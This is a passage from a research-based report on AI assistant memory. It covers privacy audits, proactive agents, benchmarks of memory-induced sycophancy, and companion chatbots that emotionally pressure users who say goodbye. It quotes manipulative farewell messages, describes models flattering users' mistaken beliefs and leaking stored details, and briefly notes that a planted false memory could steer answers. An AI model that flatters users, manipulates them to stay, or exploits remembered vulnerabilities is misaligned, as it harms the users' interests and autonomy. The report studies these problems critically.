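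Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026), in *FORGETMENOT*, tried to measure how much the visible memory leaves out. They created two fictional users with up to 83 kinds of personal detail, each unusual enough that an assistant could repeat it correctly only if it had stored it. They had these users talk to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and the companion chatbot Replika in June and July 2026, then questioned the assistants both directly and with adversarial prompts. On average, the memory visible to users showed about 20% less than the assistants had stored. The adversarial prompts revealed some details about health and harmful preferences that direct questions might have missed.

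The 20% figure is rough because the audit used only two fictional users. Some of the results may already be out of date, since the audit took place while OpenAI was rolling out its new system and shortly before Anthropic changed Claude's. The direction of the result is easier to trust, because OpenAI itself says its summary is incomplete.

### What was in the memories of 80 users?

The best evidence on what AI assistants store in memory about real users concerns the oldest version of ChatGPT's memory system. Dash and colleagues recruited 80 ChatGPT users through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. The users obtained their chat histories through their right of access under European data protection law, then donated them. About a third lived in the United States and most of the others in Europe. They had to have at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, so the sample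 leaves out casual users. Sixty-five of them had entries in memory, 2,050 in total.

*Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the larger dataset was collected from July 2025 to January 2026. Dreaming was already running by then, but Dash and colleagues counted only the entries that ChatGPT wrote with "bio", the internal tool that maintained the saved list. Their figures therefore describe saved memories, not the background synthesis or the system that OpenAI introduced in June 2026.

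ChatGPT created 96% of the memory entries without a detectable request from the user. The researchers looked for requests by searching the triggering messages for words such as "remember", "save" and "store", so they could have missed requests phrased differently, and the true share may be a little lower. But the figure is still hard to reconcile with OpenAI's description of a system that needed strong cues, unless users often gave such cues in ordinary conversation.

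The audit found personal data, as EU law defines it, in 28% of the entries. This is a poor measure of how intimate the memories were, because a name alone counts as personal data, and names appeared in 41% of the entries with personal data. A better measure is the 7% of entries with data in the special categories that the law protects more strictly, mostly about health. ChatGPT had saved health information about 35% of participants, although OpenAI's documentation stated that it had trained ChatGPT not to remember sensitive information unless asked. These percentages are all approximate, because GPT-4o's labels for personal data matched the researchers' only 74% of the time in a sample of 100 entries.

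The 52% of entries with psychological insights matter more for leverage. The category is broad enough to include a user learning what a Gantt chart is, but it also includes an entry about someone who felt lonely despite having friends and family. Another was about a user who relied heavily on ChatGPT's advice because they were short of money and couldn't easily see their doctors. This entry closely resembles the notes that marked users as gameable in the experiment by Williams and colleagues.

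Dash and colleagues also report that 84% of the memories were grounded in what the user had said, but they measured this by how much of an entry's wording also appeared in the user's history, including earlier memories. "User tends to overreact" would score well even if the user had been quoting their sister to disagree with her. In a stricter check, GPT-4o judged whether each entry followed from the conversation. It classed 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as reasonable inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. One user had asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT recorded that the user likes Nirvana. A few entries probably scored badly only because they came from uploaded files that GPT-4o couldn't see.

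The saved list was also selective. In the conversations that produced memories, ChatGPT wrote an entry after about one message in eleven. When the researchers used open models to imitate the process and write a memory for every message, the share with sensitive information rose from 28% to 32–35%, and the share with psychological content from 52% to 55–59%. Dreaming works from the conversations, which therefore contained a good deal that the list left out.

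### How do Claude and Gemini compare?

Claude's memory is on by default for individual users. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains that Claude saves separate topics as people chat, including their work, their projects and the people in their lives. The previous system summarised conversations after they ended. In August 2026, Anthropic also began sharing one memory between ordinary chats and Claude Cowork, which carries out longer tasks.

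Anthropic restricts what goes into this memory more tightly than OpenAI does. According to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, Claude does not store subjects such as health or beliefs by default. Users can turn these on, for instance so that Claude accounts for a gluten allergy when it suggests recipes, and Claude then shows a notice each time it saves such information. It never stores criminal history, immigration status or government identity numbers. OpenAI warns users that sensitive information they share can appear in ChatGPT's memory.

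The restriction covers saved memory but not the conversations themselves. On paid plans, Claude can search past chats, except for incognito chats and a few others. If someone told Claude about their father's cancer, there might therefore be no note about it in memory, but the whole conversation would still be searchable. In both ChatGPT and Claude, a saved memory can also remain after the user deletes the chat it came from.

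The audit by Jarin and colleagues provides evidence of a different risk with Gemini, whose long-term memory is on by default, as it is in the other four assistants they tested. In a proof-of-concept test, Gemini had access to email and disclosed stored details, some of them highly sensitive, to an outside recipient, with a leakage rate of 31.9%. A scammer could use such details to persuade the user, so an assistant can supply leverage even if it never tries to influence its user.

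The researchers also found that assistants may store personal details from text that people paste in. When the pasted text contained a phrase such as "remember", Copilot stored 25% more, Claude 15% more and Gemini 10% more than in ordinary conversations. People often paste emails and notes to get help with a reply, and may not expect the assistant to store anything in them.

### Assistants that write first

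Until recently, an assistant with a stored note about someone's fear could use it only after that person opened a conversation. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (2025) announced, "Now ChatGPT can start the conversation". Pulse, which OpenAI first offered to its Pro subscribers in September 2025, prepares a daily set of personalised updates. According to OpenAI, as quoted by VentureBeat, it combines its memory of the user with their chat history and direct feedback each night to work out what is most relevant to them.

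In the autumn of 2026, three companies went further and released agents that keep working between conversations.

| Agent | Launch | What it can draw on | How it can start contact | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Muse | 8 September | The goals people share and the data it holds for them | Suggests ideas and advances goals on its own, through its app or WhatsApp | Adults in the United States, at launch |
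| OpenAI's dots | 29 September | ChatGPT memory, connected apps and feedback | Offers help before the user asks | Adults on paid plans in most regions |
| Anthropic's Claude Duet | 21 October | Claude's memory and connected apps | Sends a morning brief, and messages when something needs attention | Some US subscribers, by waiting list |

Dots are the most widely available of the three. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, from 2 December 2026, announces their extension to the Plus plan worldwide. In one of its examples, a dot finds that a television the user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper, checks whether the shop will match the price, and starts a refund request once the user approves. OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* says that a dot begins with context from ChatGPT's memory and then learns how the person likes to work. People can reach it by text message,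 Slack or voice call as well as in ChatGPT.

Duet is more restrained about how often it messages users. In *Introducing Claude Duet* (2026), Anthropic promises that after the morning brief, Duet will message users only when something needs their attention, and that it will check with them before acting on their behalf. It watches their connected apps throughout the day to decide when something needs their attention.

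Meta similarly describes Muse as an agent that "proactively helps people meet their goals and suggests ideas" (*Introducing Muse*, 2026). Ortutay (2026) reports in *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* that Muse can fill in forms and negotiate for its user, and that it keeps the user's data on a dedicated virtual machine. Ortutay also quotes an essay in which Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, imagines agents that work around the clock to improve people's relationships, health and finances. To do this well, an agent would have to know a great deal about a person's weak points.

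### Which of the five requirements do these products meet?

Current memory features store **intimate content**. The saved list that Dash and colleagues studied included fears, loneliness and reliance on the assistant, and ChatGPT can now draw on far more. Claude's default settings keep out some of the most sensitive subjects, but Anthropic's list of examples doesn't include a fear of losing one's job. Claude might well save that fear as ordinary context about work, and the sister's opinion as context about the people in the user's life.

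Some assistants can also **contact users first**, mainly paying customers. The companies describe practical uses that most people would welcome, such as warning of a rising bill or a calendar clash. But an agent that can spot a cheaper television could also spot that the coaching plan is due for renewal on Friday, and choose when to bring it up.

**Knowledge of the user's current mood** is partial. Few entries in the saved list recorded an emotion, and a saved emotion soon goes out of date. An assistant can infer someone's mood from the message they have just sent, but when it writes first, it would have to guess from older chats, the calendar or the inbox. An agent with access to all three could sometimes guess well, for example after an email turning the user down for a promotion. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic describes a feature that keeps a running estimate of mood.

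**A record of past reactions** is also partial. Nothing in the public documentation corresponds to MERIT's list of which appeals had worked on each customer. The closest thing is the feedback that dots learn from. OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese launch announcement, says dots learn a person's preferences, way of thinking and standards while working with them. That record of how someone likes their work done overlaps only slightly with a record of what persuades them.

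But a searchable history may contain a user's past reactions even if no field is labelled for them. The 300 people in the *Bowling with ChatGPT* dataset had each sent ChatGPT an average of about 2,750 messages. A history that long could easily include ten occasions when the assistant gave advice and the user later mentioned following or ignoring it. In the worked example of the fear type and the social type, ten were enough to identify the right appeal with some confidence. To use them, a model would have to find the relevant exchanges, identify the kind of appeal in each and work out what the user did next.

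The last step used to be the hardest, because people rarely report back on whether they took a suggestion. But if the assistant has access to email and a receipt for the coaching plan arrives an hour after it recommended the plan, it can connect the two without asking. It is still unknown whether current models would do this reliably across months of conversation, and none of the audits described here tested it.

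**An aim that departs from the user's interest** is the requirement with the least public evidence. Neither the audits nor the companies' documentation shows an instruction to use remembered weaknesses for persuasion, and some of the published commitments count as evidence against such an aim. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid their models to manipulate users, and *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta promised to keep conversations with Muse away from advertising.

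That promise doesn't rule out other aims. A company that sells no advertising can still want people to renew a subscription or come back more often, and Meta already trains its AI characters for engagement. Companies seldom publish the full instructions and training rewards behind a product, so outsiders can't see most of what would settle the question, and a lack of evidence is only weak reassurance.

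Current memory features don't keep a record of which appeals have worked on a user, but a company could compile one without building a new database. It could add a few sentences to the system prompt telling the model to search past chats for advice the user followed and to word the next offer the same way. There is no public evidence that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta has done this.

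## Does memory make assistants tell users what they want to hear?

Stored information can distort an assistant's answers even when nobody uses it to persuade the user. In memory-induced sycophancy, an assistant agrees with or flatters its user because of something it has stored rather than anything in the current message. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it had no evidence that memory broadly increased sycophancy. In several benchmarks since then, memory has often made models more sycophantic.

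Suppose the user in the coaching example had insisted in March that the rumours meant redundancy, and the assistant had explained why they didn't. The system might store only "User believes they will be made redundant." In September, without mentioning redundancy, the user asks why their manager has offered them a new project. A sycophantic assistant might reply that the offer is probably a last test before the cuts, because that fits the stored belief.

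### PersistBench: a search for cases that fail

PersistBench, published by Pulipaka and colleagues in February 2026, tests for two problems: assistants using memory to tell users what they want to hear, and assistants bringing a memory from one part of someone's life into an unrelated question. Each of its 500 cases pairs a list of stored notes with a question. In 200 cases, the notes contain a belief or trait of the user, and the question needs an objective answer. Another 200 test for the second problem. The last 100 check that the assistant still uses notes it needs, since it could otherwise score well by ignoring memory.

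The researchers searched for cases that make models fail, so these cases are not a sample of ordinary use. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a few notes and a question, three other models answered, and a judge model scored how much the notes distorted each answer. A search algorithm then produced variations on the cases that caused the worst failures. The researchers tested the best candidates on more models, added harmless notes until the cases averaged ten notes each, and discarded any case that seemed unnatural.

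Across 18 models, the median failure rate was 53% for using memories in the wrong context and 97% for sycophancy. Because of how the researchers found the cases, these figures don't measure how often assistants fail in everyday use. The scoring was also strict, since each model answered each question three times and failed the case if any answer was bad. With only one answer per case, the medians drop to about 28% and 87%. GPT-5.2 did best on both tests, but it failed 59% of the sycophancy cases under the strict rule and 36% with a single answer.

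Two control tests suggest that the notes caused most of the sycophancy. Without notes, five of the models failed about 30% of these cases on average. Even that figure may be too high, because the judge could see the notes and may have penalised answers for matching a belief the model had never seen. When Pulipaka and colleagues replaced the notes in some cases with notes from unrelated cases, failure rates fell to between 6% and 42%.

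Models that remember well can still be sycophantic. Gemini 3 Pro failed only 4% of the cases in which it needed its notes, but all of the sycophancy cases. When the researchers filtered the notes to keep only those whose text closely resembled the question, average sycophancy failures fell from 88% to 14%, but failures to use helpful notes rose from 20% to 97%. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026), another benchmark of this problem, recommends that tests of such filters also track how much useful personalisation survives.

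### MIST: from a conversation to a wrong answer

PersistBench supplies finished notes, so it can't show how a harmful note is created. MIST, which Bensal and colleagues released in June 2026, starts with a conversation instead.

1. The researchers take a multiple-choice question with a known answer. They used 398 questions on science and medicine and 200 on everyday moral choices.
2. A language model invents a belief that would lead someone to one particular wrong answer.
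3. Two language models act out a conversation of up to four turns each. One plays a user who holds the belief, and the other plays an assistant who politely corrects it. The user doesn't give way.
4. One of three commercial memory systems (Mem0, MemOS or Zep) turns the conversation into notes.
5. The model being tested answers the original question with no context, with the full conversation, and with only the notes.

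Let $c_i$ be the correct answer to question $i$, $w_i$ the wrong answer that the user's belief leads to, $a_i$ the model's answer with no context, and $b_i$ its answer with the conversation or the notes. The sycophancy rate is

$$\frac{N(a_i = c_i \text{ and } b_i = w_i)}{N(a_i = c_i)},$$

where $N$ is the number of questions for which the statement in brackets is true. In words, it is the share of questions the model got right by itself on which it then switched to the user's wrong answer. Questions that the model couldn't answer anyway don't count.

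On moral questions, GPT-5.2 switched 5.7% of the time with the full conversation and 41.2% of the time with Mem0's notes. On science questions, the rate rose only from 1.1% to 3.5%. The table gives the rates on moral questions for all five models. Its figures for GPT-5.2 differ slightly from those above because they average three runs instead of five.

| Model | Full conversation | Mem0 | MemOS | Zep |
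|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 6.1% | 41.0% | 34.6% | 17.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.6% | 40.2% | 22.3% | 15.9% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 6.4% | 55.3% | 47.9% | 21.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 16.2% | 69.8% | 61.1% | 31.8% |
| MiniMax 2.5 | 9.1% | 46.7% | 30.6% | 17.3% |

Bensal and colleagues suggest that results were much worse on the moral questions because models defer to users more when a question is ambiguous and they are less sure of the answer. In mathematics, where GPT-5.2 gets nearly everything right, they found no meaningful sycophancy. But some of the moral "errors" are also debatable. In one question, a bully demands everyone's lunch money, and the answer marked correct is to stand up to him rather than run out of the room. If an assistant remembers that the user prefers to avoid confrontation and recommends leaving, it hasn't clearly made a mistake. The source dataset excluded controversial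 moral norms, but people can agree on a norm and still disagree about a case. The 41% therefore probably overstates how often memory led GPT-5.2 to give bad advice. The difference between the conversation and the notes is more reliable, because the questions were the same.

### What the notes leave out

The main cause seems to be extraction, the step that selects what to store. Mem0 mostly kept the user's claim and dropped the assistant's correction. In one conversation, the user argued that a man named John should break up with his girlfriend by text message, and the assistant made the case for doing it in person. Mem0 stored the user's opinion and the reasons for it. With that note in the prompt, the model switched to recommending the text message.

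Bensal and colleagues also varied how the assistant and the user behaved in the conversation. With Mem0, GPT-5.2's rate was almost the same whether the assistant had agreed with the user's mistake (43.7%) or firmly challenged it (42.1%). With Zep, which keeps some of what the assistant writes, a challenge lowered the rate from 24.8% to 15.7%. What the user wrote had a much larger effect. With Mem0, the rate fell from 42.1% to 6.9% if the user eventually admitted the mistake.

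The way a prompt presents the text also affects sycophancy. With a minimal prompt, sycophancy on moral questions was 12.6% with the transcript and 27.7% with the notes. Presenting the same transcript as a list of memories raised the rate from 12.6% to 21.4%.

Notes can also correct the model. When the user held the right view, Mem0's notes led GPT-5.2 to the right answer on 87% of the moral questions and 38% of the science questions that it had got wrong by itself. The 87% figure is rough because GPT-5.2 got only about ten of the 200 moral questions wrong by itself. Still, the notes seem to pull the model towards the user's belief, whether or not it is true.

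The researchers tried three fixes on Mem0, and checked with a separate test that the system could still recall facts.

| Change to Mem0 | Sycophancy, moral questions | Sycophancy, science questions | Correct answers on the recall test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.0% | 4.3% | 73.6% |
| Warn the model that notes may contain opinions or misconceptions | 26.5% | 2.4% | 72.6% |
| Extract notes from the assistant's messages too | 20.3% | 2.2% | 75.2% |
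| Store a short summary of the conversation instead of notes | 12.8% | 1.3% | 75.7% |

The summaries were roughly as short as ordinary notes, so their advantage probably came from recording both sides of the conversation. But there was no way to update them, and contradictions would build up over a long history. To extract notes from the assistant's messages with Mem0, the researchers relabelled those messages as the user's, so the notes often credited the user with the assistant's correction. In the break-up example, the new note described the user as favouring a text message but also believing that breakups should happen in person. The note was false, although it led the model to the right answer. Bensal and colleagues don't recommend using this version in a product, and suggest instructing the extractor to record the user's and the assistant's positions separately.

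### When the right memory is there

Better notes would solve only part of the problem. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models use memories properly once they have them. For example, a model should ignore a user's preference when answering a factual question, follow evidence over memory, and use the latest version of a preference that has changed. In tests of the small model Qwen3-8B with three memory systems, the system had retrieved the relevant memory in just over 60% of errors.

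In these tests, the full conversation also increased sycophancy. On factual questions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash followed the user's mistaken idea 18.7% of the time with no memory, 32.7% with the full conversation, and between 32% and 43% with each of seven memory systems. One likely reason these results differ from MIST's is that MIST's conversations include an assistant correcting the user, which gives the model the right answer.

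Changed preferences also caused errors. The A-Mem system retrieved both the old and the new preference in 98.6% of cases, but Qwen3-8B still answered only 24% of them correctly. Retractions worked much better in MIST, although with a stronger model. They may also work better because someone who admits a mistake leaves a clear record of having changed their mind, whereas a change of taste can leave two notes that both look current.

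When Xiang and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V4-Flash "Are you sure?", its average accuracy fell by 10 to 28 points, depending on how it had received its memories. Telling the model to use memory only when appropriate helped it follow evidence but made its personalised recommendations 13 to 21 points less accurate.

Even a true and relevant memory can mislead an assistant. *MemAdapter* (Ning, Meng and colleagues, 2026) includes a test with only such memories, and accuracy fell from 96.0% without them to 77.3% with them. Whenever a right answer became wrong, the new answer followed the memory. In the paper's example, the assistant remembers that the user is a cardiologist, which should affect how technical its explanation is but not which treatment it recommends for a particular patient.

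Ning and colleagues also ran MemSyco-Bench on a newer model, GPT-5.6-sol. Its average accuracy ranged from 47% to 86% across five memory systems, compared with 25% to 39% for Qwen3-8B. With two of the systems, GPT-5.6-sol followed evidence over memory almost every time. This test had no version without memory, so it is unclear how many of the remaining errors were due to memory. On PersistBench, DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed 77% to 82% of the sycophancy cases.

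The proposed fix changes how the model uses the notes but leaves the notes themselves unchanged. Before answering, the model generates situations in which each note would be misleading and sets limits on what the note may affect in the current answer. It then checks the answer against those limits. This reduced DeepSeek-V4-Flash's failure rate on PersistBench to between 51% and 59%, but it made GPT-5.6-sol worse at using valid preferences with three of the five memory systems.

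### Real conversations and very long ones

The benchmarks so far used invented users. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of real conversations between 38 American students and GPT-4.1 Mini for *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. Each student used a single continuous thread and sent an average of 90 messages. The researchers then asked five models about ten personal conflicts adapted from Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Each model answered with no context, with a student's conversations, or with a memory profile that a model had distilled from those conversations. The researchers counted an answer as sycophantic if it gave no hint that the person had done something wrong.

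| Model | Sycophantic answers with no context | Change with the conversations | Change with the memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No clear change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No clear change | No clear change |

In three of the five models, a short profile therefore increased agreement much more than the conversations it came from, as notes did in MIST. However, the profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and Jain and colleagues think this instruction may have mattered more than the information in the profile. They also had to build the profiles themselves, because companies don't let researchers test their memory features in this way. The result for GPT-5.1 shows that greater agreement isn't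 inevitable.

The researchers also asked GPT-4.1 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 to explain political issues. The explanations became closer to a student's views when the model could work out those views, but having the student's conversations in the prompt wasn't enough by itself. Matching a user's outlook requires a fairly accurate picture of the user, while flattery may need little information about them.

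Length alone can also make assistants more sycophantic. When Jain and colleagues filled the prompt with conversations of the same length that contained nothing about the student, sycophantic answers rose by 5 points in GPT-4.1 Mini, 9 in Gemini 2.5 Pro and 15 in Llama 4 Scout. Llama also produced nonsense with 38% of the students' conversations. A few extra turns seem to matter less, since failure rates on PersistBench hardly changed when Pulipaka and colleagues put its questions at the end of conversations with three to five user turns.

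Some conversations are far longer than any of these. Jain and colleagues cite a *New York Times* report about a ChatGPT user who became convinced, over a 300-hour conversation, that he had discovered a new mathematical formula. The students' threads averaged about 34,000 tokens, so the study can't show how models behave after hundreds of hours. The single case also can't show whether the conversation's length caused the delusion or the growing delusion kept the conversation going.

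### How close is this to manipulation?

Most definitions of manipulation don't cover these failures, because the models agreed too readily without following any strategy. Nobody had told them to sell anything, and a note about a correct belief moved their answers towards the truth. A sycophantic answer also supports what the user already thinks, whereas a persuader often wants to change it.

But the tests do show that very little stored text can steer a leading model. Mem0's notes on the moral questions averaged 47 tokens, or about two sentences. In real use, a user may have forgotten the remark behind such a note, and their question may give no sign of it. Anyone who can write or alter the notes, including an attacker who plants a false memory, could use them to steer the model's answers.

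A seller may also need only a belief that the user already holds. In the coaching example, the user already fears redundancy, so the company doesn't have to create that fear. If the assistant merely agrees in September that the job is at risk, the £40 plan looks more necessary, even if nobody has told the assistant to sell it. Agreement may also earn trust, as it did in the experiment by Eder and colleagues.

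Memory could entrench a belief in the same way. The user mentions a worry, the system stores it as a belief, and the assistant's later answers support it. The user then repeats it with more confidence, and the system stores a firmer version. The benchmarks test only how a stored note affects the answer. To test the rest, researchers would have to follow people for several months, store the belief for some and delete it for others, and measure how sure each person remained. In MIST, the most effective correction was for the user to admit the mistake, but people have little reason to do that while their assistant keeps agreeing with them.

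## How do companion chatbots use remembered intimacy to keep users engaged?

A company that sells companionship has a stronger reason to remember its customers than one that sells help with spreadsheets. Suppose someone has talked to a companion chatbot every evening since their divorce. It can mention their dog by name and ask how Saturday with the children went, so the two seem to have a shared past. Switching to another app would mean explaining the divorce again, and leaving may feel like losing someone. The company can also use what the chatbot remembers to draw the user back after a week away, with a message such as: "It's Thursday, and you told me Thursdays are the hardest. Do you want to talk?"

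Users describe both a shared past with their chatbot and a sense of loss, but the idea that companion apps use intimate memories to win back people who have drifted away is an inference from what products can already do. The companion app Replika has long-term memory on by default, and some general-purpose assistants now message their users first, but neither fact shows that companion apps use memories this way. There is much better evidence that companion apps use a simpler tactic, putting emotional pressure on people as they say goodbye.

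### What do the apps write when someone says goodbye?

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas and colleagues first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots, since they could simply close the app. In records from three chatbots, between 11.5% and 23.2% of conversations included a farewell. The share was higher in longer conversations and exceeded half in some of the longest. An app can therefore sometimes detect from the text that a user is about to leave.

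The researchers then audited six popular companion apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with the chatbot and then sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now." The researchers repeated this 200 times per app, and two of them classified the replies.

| App | Emotionally manipulative replies |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
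| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average for the first five apps was 37.4%. About a third of the manipulative replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon. About a fifth implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot, and another fifth pressed the user to answer. Others hinted at something worth staying for (16%), role-played holding the user back (13%) or carried on as if the user had not said goodbye (3%). Some replies combined two tactics.

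Flourish is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, and the researchers had predicted that it would behave differently. Its result shows that a companion app doesn't have to be clingy. The audit can't show whether the other companies intended their companions to be clingy. Users create the characters on Character.AI, so some of the clinginess there may come from amateur writers who like melodrama. It could also come from a company's instructions or from training that rewards engagement.

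### How much longer did people stay?

To measure the effect of such replies, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with "Jessie", a companion built on GPT-4. The software then prompted them to say goodbye, and Jessie replied with one of six fixed messages. After that, they could leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange ending with one of these messages (the neutral one was worded differently) and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

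| Reply to the goodbye | Time spent afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to stop using the app (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| "But before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Role-played grabbing of the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| "Wait, what? You're just going to leave?" | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
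| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

All five manipulative replies kept people longer than the neutral one. The hint about "one more thing" kept them for an extra 82 seconds and produced the paper's headline figure, an increase of up to 14 times in the number of messages people sent afterward. That increase is so large partly because people hardly ever wrote anything after a neutral farewell.

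For a company, the direct gain may be tiny. If each tactic is as common as it was in the audit, a manipulative reply holds people for about 40 seconds longer on average than a neutral one. Suppose a fifth of conversations include a goodbye and 37% of goodbyes get a manipulative reply. That adds about three seconds to the average conversation:

$$0.2 \times 0.37 \times 40 \approx 3.$$

This estimate is rough because it combines data from real apps with data from a laboratory chat and ignores any effect on whether people come back the next day. Still, it makes deliberate design a less obvious explanation than it seems from the 14-fold figure.

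Afterwards, people rated how angry, curious, guilty and entertained they had felt when they read Jessie's reply. Curiosity statistically explained the effect of the "one more thing" message on how long people stayed and how many messages and words they wrote. With all five replies, anger explained some of the extra messages and words but not the extra time, which fits a short burst of pushback. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained any of these effects. These analyses are only suggestive, because people reported their feelings after they had already stayed or left.

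The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people wrote back after a manipulative reply. Three quarters of them repeated that they were leaving, and 43% were polite about it. When a chatbot named Jessie described grabbing one user by the arm, the user offered to talk again after eight that evening. Only 15% of people reacted negatively overall, but a third did when the chatbot described grabbing them.

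Some tactics are riskier for a company than others. Pleading and role-played restraint made people much more inclined to quit the app, warn others about it and think the company deserved a lawsuit. The "one more thing" message had none of these effects, even though people rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. A company that watched only for complaints and cancellations could therefore miss the tactic that worked best. However, people were reporting their intentions about an imaginary app, and real users might be more or less forgiving of a companion they liked.

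### Did any of these tactics depend on memory?

None of the pleas studied used remembered intimacy to keep users engaged. In the experiment, everyone in a group received the same sentence, whatever they had told the chatbot, Jessie. In the audit, the researchers used new accounts or fresh conversations so that earlier ones couldn't affect the reply. One version of the plea began "I exist solely for you, remember?", but it didn't refer to anything the user had disclosed.

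A further experiment with 1,160 people found that the "one more thing" message worked equally well after five or fifteen minutes of conversation with the companion. This suggests that appealing to curiosity doesn't require a relationship, although ten extra minutes does little to build one. Guilt may depend more on closeness. The researchers had expected it to play little part in a first conversation, because people mostly feel guilty towards those they are already close to.

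Memory would let a companion app personalize its plea for a user to stay. It might write to a divorced user, "You told me that everyone leaves. Now you're leaving too." That seems crueller than "Please don't leave, I need you!", and it might keep the user chatting longer or make them quit the app immediately. A trial could compare the same plea with a true detail from the user's history, an invented detail and no detail.

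Bringing someone back after they have closed the app is harder than keeping them there when they say goodbye, so a remembered detail may matter more as a reason to return. These experiments didn't test that. The wording alone also wouldn't reveal the purpose of such a message. "You told me Thursdays are the hardest" could come from a companion set up to check on people when they are low. If the app sends it only to people whose subscriptions are about to expire, the purpose is probably to keep them paying.

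### What do teenagers report about a shared past?

Users' accounts give some idea of what attachment looks like after months, which experiments with strangers can't show. For *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) collected 895,600 posts from 260 Reddit communities. They used keywords and a small language model to find posts about AI relationships that teenagers had probably written, then extracted 17,053 quotations from 3,930 of them. Software grouped similar quotations, and the researchers interpreted the groups as 53 topics under seven themes.

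The data can't show how common dependence is, because the keyword search favoured posts that combined attachment with distress or social problems. The researchers also inferred age from clues such as mentions of exams or parents. In a check of 1,000 posts, 95% of those the model labelled as relevant to teenagers were relevant, but it missed about a quarter of the relevant posts.

Namvarpour and colleagues argue that three things make a companion chatbot feel like a partner in a relationship. It responds to what the user has just written. Repeated conversations and remembered details give it a shared past with the user. A stable name, personality and emotional style make it seem that someone is there. A character in a novel can have a personality, but it can't answer the reader or remember earlier conversations.

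Users did some of the remembering themselves by writing biographies for their characters, correcting details the chatbot had forgotten and saving old conversations. One person copied their chats into another account to continue with the same characters. Another thought they could rebuild a character on a different service but that it wouldn't feel like the same companion. If that view is typical, letting people export their chat history would make leaving only somewhat easier, because the new model would still write differently.

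In one post, a user described repeatedly renewing a paid plan because losing access felt unbearable. Another user felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot, even though they knew it wasn't real. The experiment with Jessie found no sign that guilt kept people talking, but the second user's account is a reason to test guilt again in longer relationships. The posts can't show how much of the attachment was due to memory, since the chatbots were also responsive, always available and good at simulating emotion.

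The study's advice is to give users control over a companion's memory. People differ in what they want a companion to keep, so they should be able to see, correct and delete what it has stored. Companies shouldn't use remembered details to make a companion seem irreplaceable. In the divorce example, the companion could still ask about the dog, but it shouldn't write, "Nobody else knows you like I do."

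Namvarpour and colleagues recommend that companions let conversations end naturally and never express jealousy, neediness or distress when someone leaves. They say users should be able to pause a relationship, reset it or take its history elsewhere without emotional pressure. The researchers propose a layer of software around the model to enforce such rules, for instance by flagging a reply that tries to make a user feel guilty for leaving, but they haven't tested one. They also warn that giving people more ownership of a companion's memories could deepen their attachment to it.

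### Why do people want a companion to remember them?

Many of the same posts describe ways the companions helped. Teenagers used them when their parents were unavailable, their friends didn't know what to say or a therapy appointment was too far off. One teenager found it easier to describe panic through a role-played scene than to explain it to someone directly. Another tried out different pronouns and realised that their assigned gender didn't fit them. A third practised romantic conversations and then told their crush how they felt.

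Companions can also make people less lonely. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* cites earlier research, also led by De Freitas, that attributes this to people feeling heard. In one dataset from that research, 314 people talked to a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes a day over a week. This is evidence of a short-term benefit but doesn't show that memory contributed. In the five-day DeepMind trial, people grew closer to the model at about the same rate whether or not it remembered them.

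Over a longer period, being remembered is attractive because someone who has explained their divorce once may not want to explain it again every evening. Forgetting can also hurt, as it did for the student whose voice assistant forgot their cat's name. In the Reddit posts, one person kept reminding a character of their shared history, but it kept forgetting.

Changes to a companion's personality can upset people even more. When Replika removed erotic role-play, users reported reactions that resembled grief. In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and initially removed GPT-4o from the standard menu. One user compared the change to an unwanted breakup. After a backlash, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users, which gave free users who were attached to it a reason to subscribe, whether or not the company intended that. Another person in the Reddit data described a character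 as dead after an update changed its personality.

A company therefore can't make a companion safer just by wiping its memory or replacing its model overnight, because some users will experience that as a loss. Some teenagers objected to age limits for a similar reason. They supported restrictions on sexual content but didn't want to lose the conversations that helped them cope. Advance notice and time to adjust would reduce the distress without leaving a manipulative design in place.

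### What do lawsuits allege?

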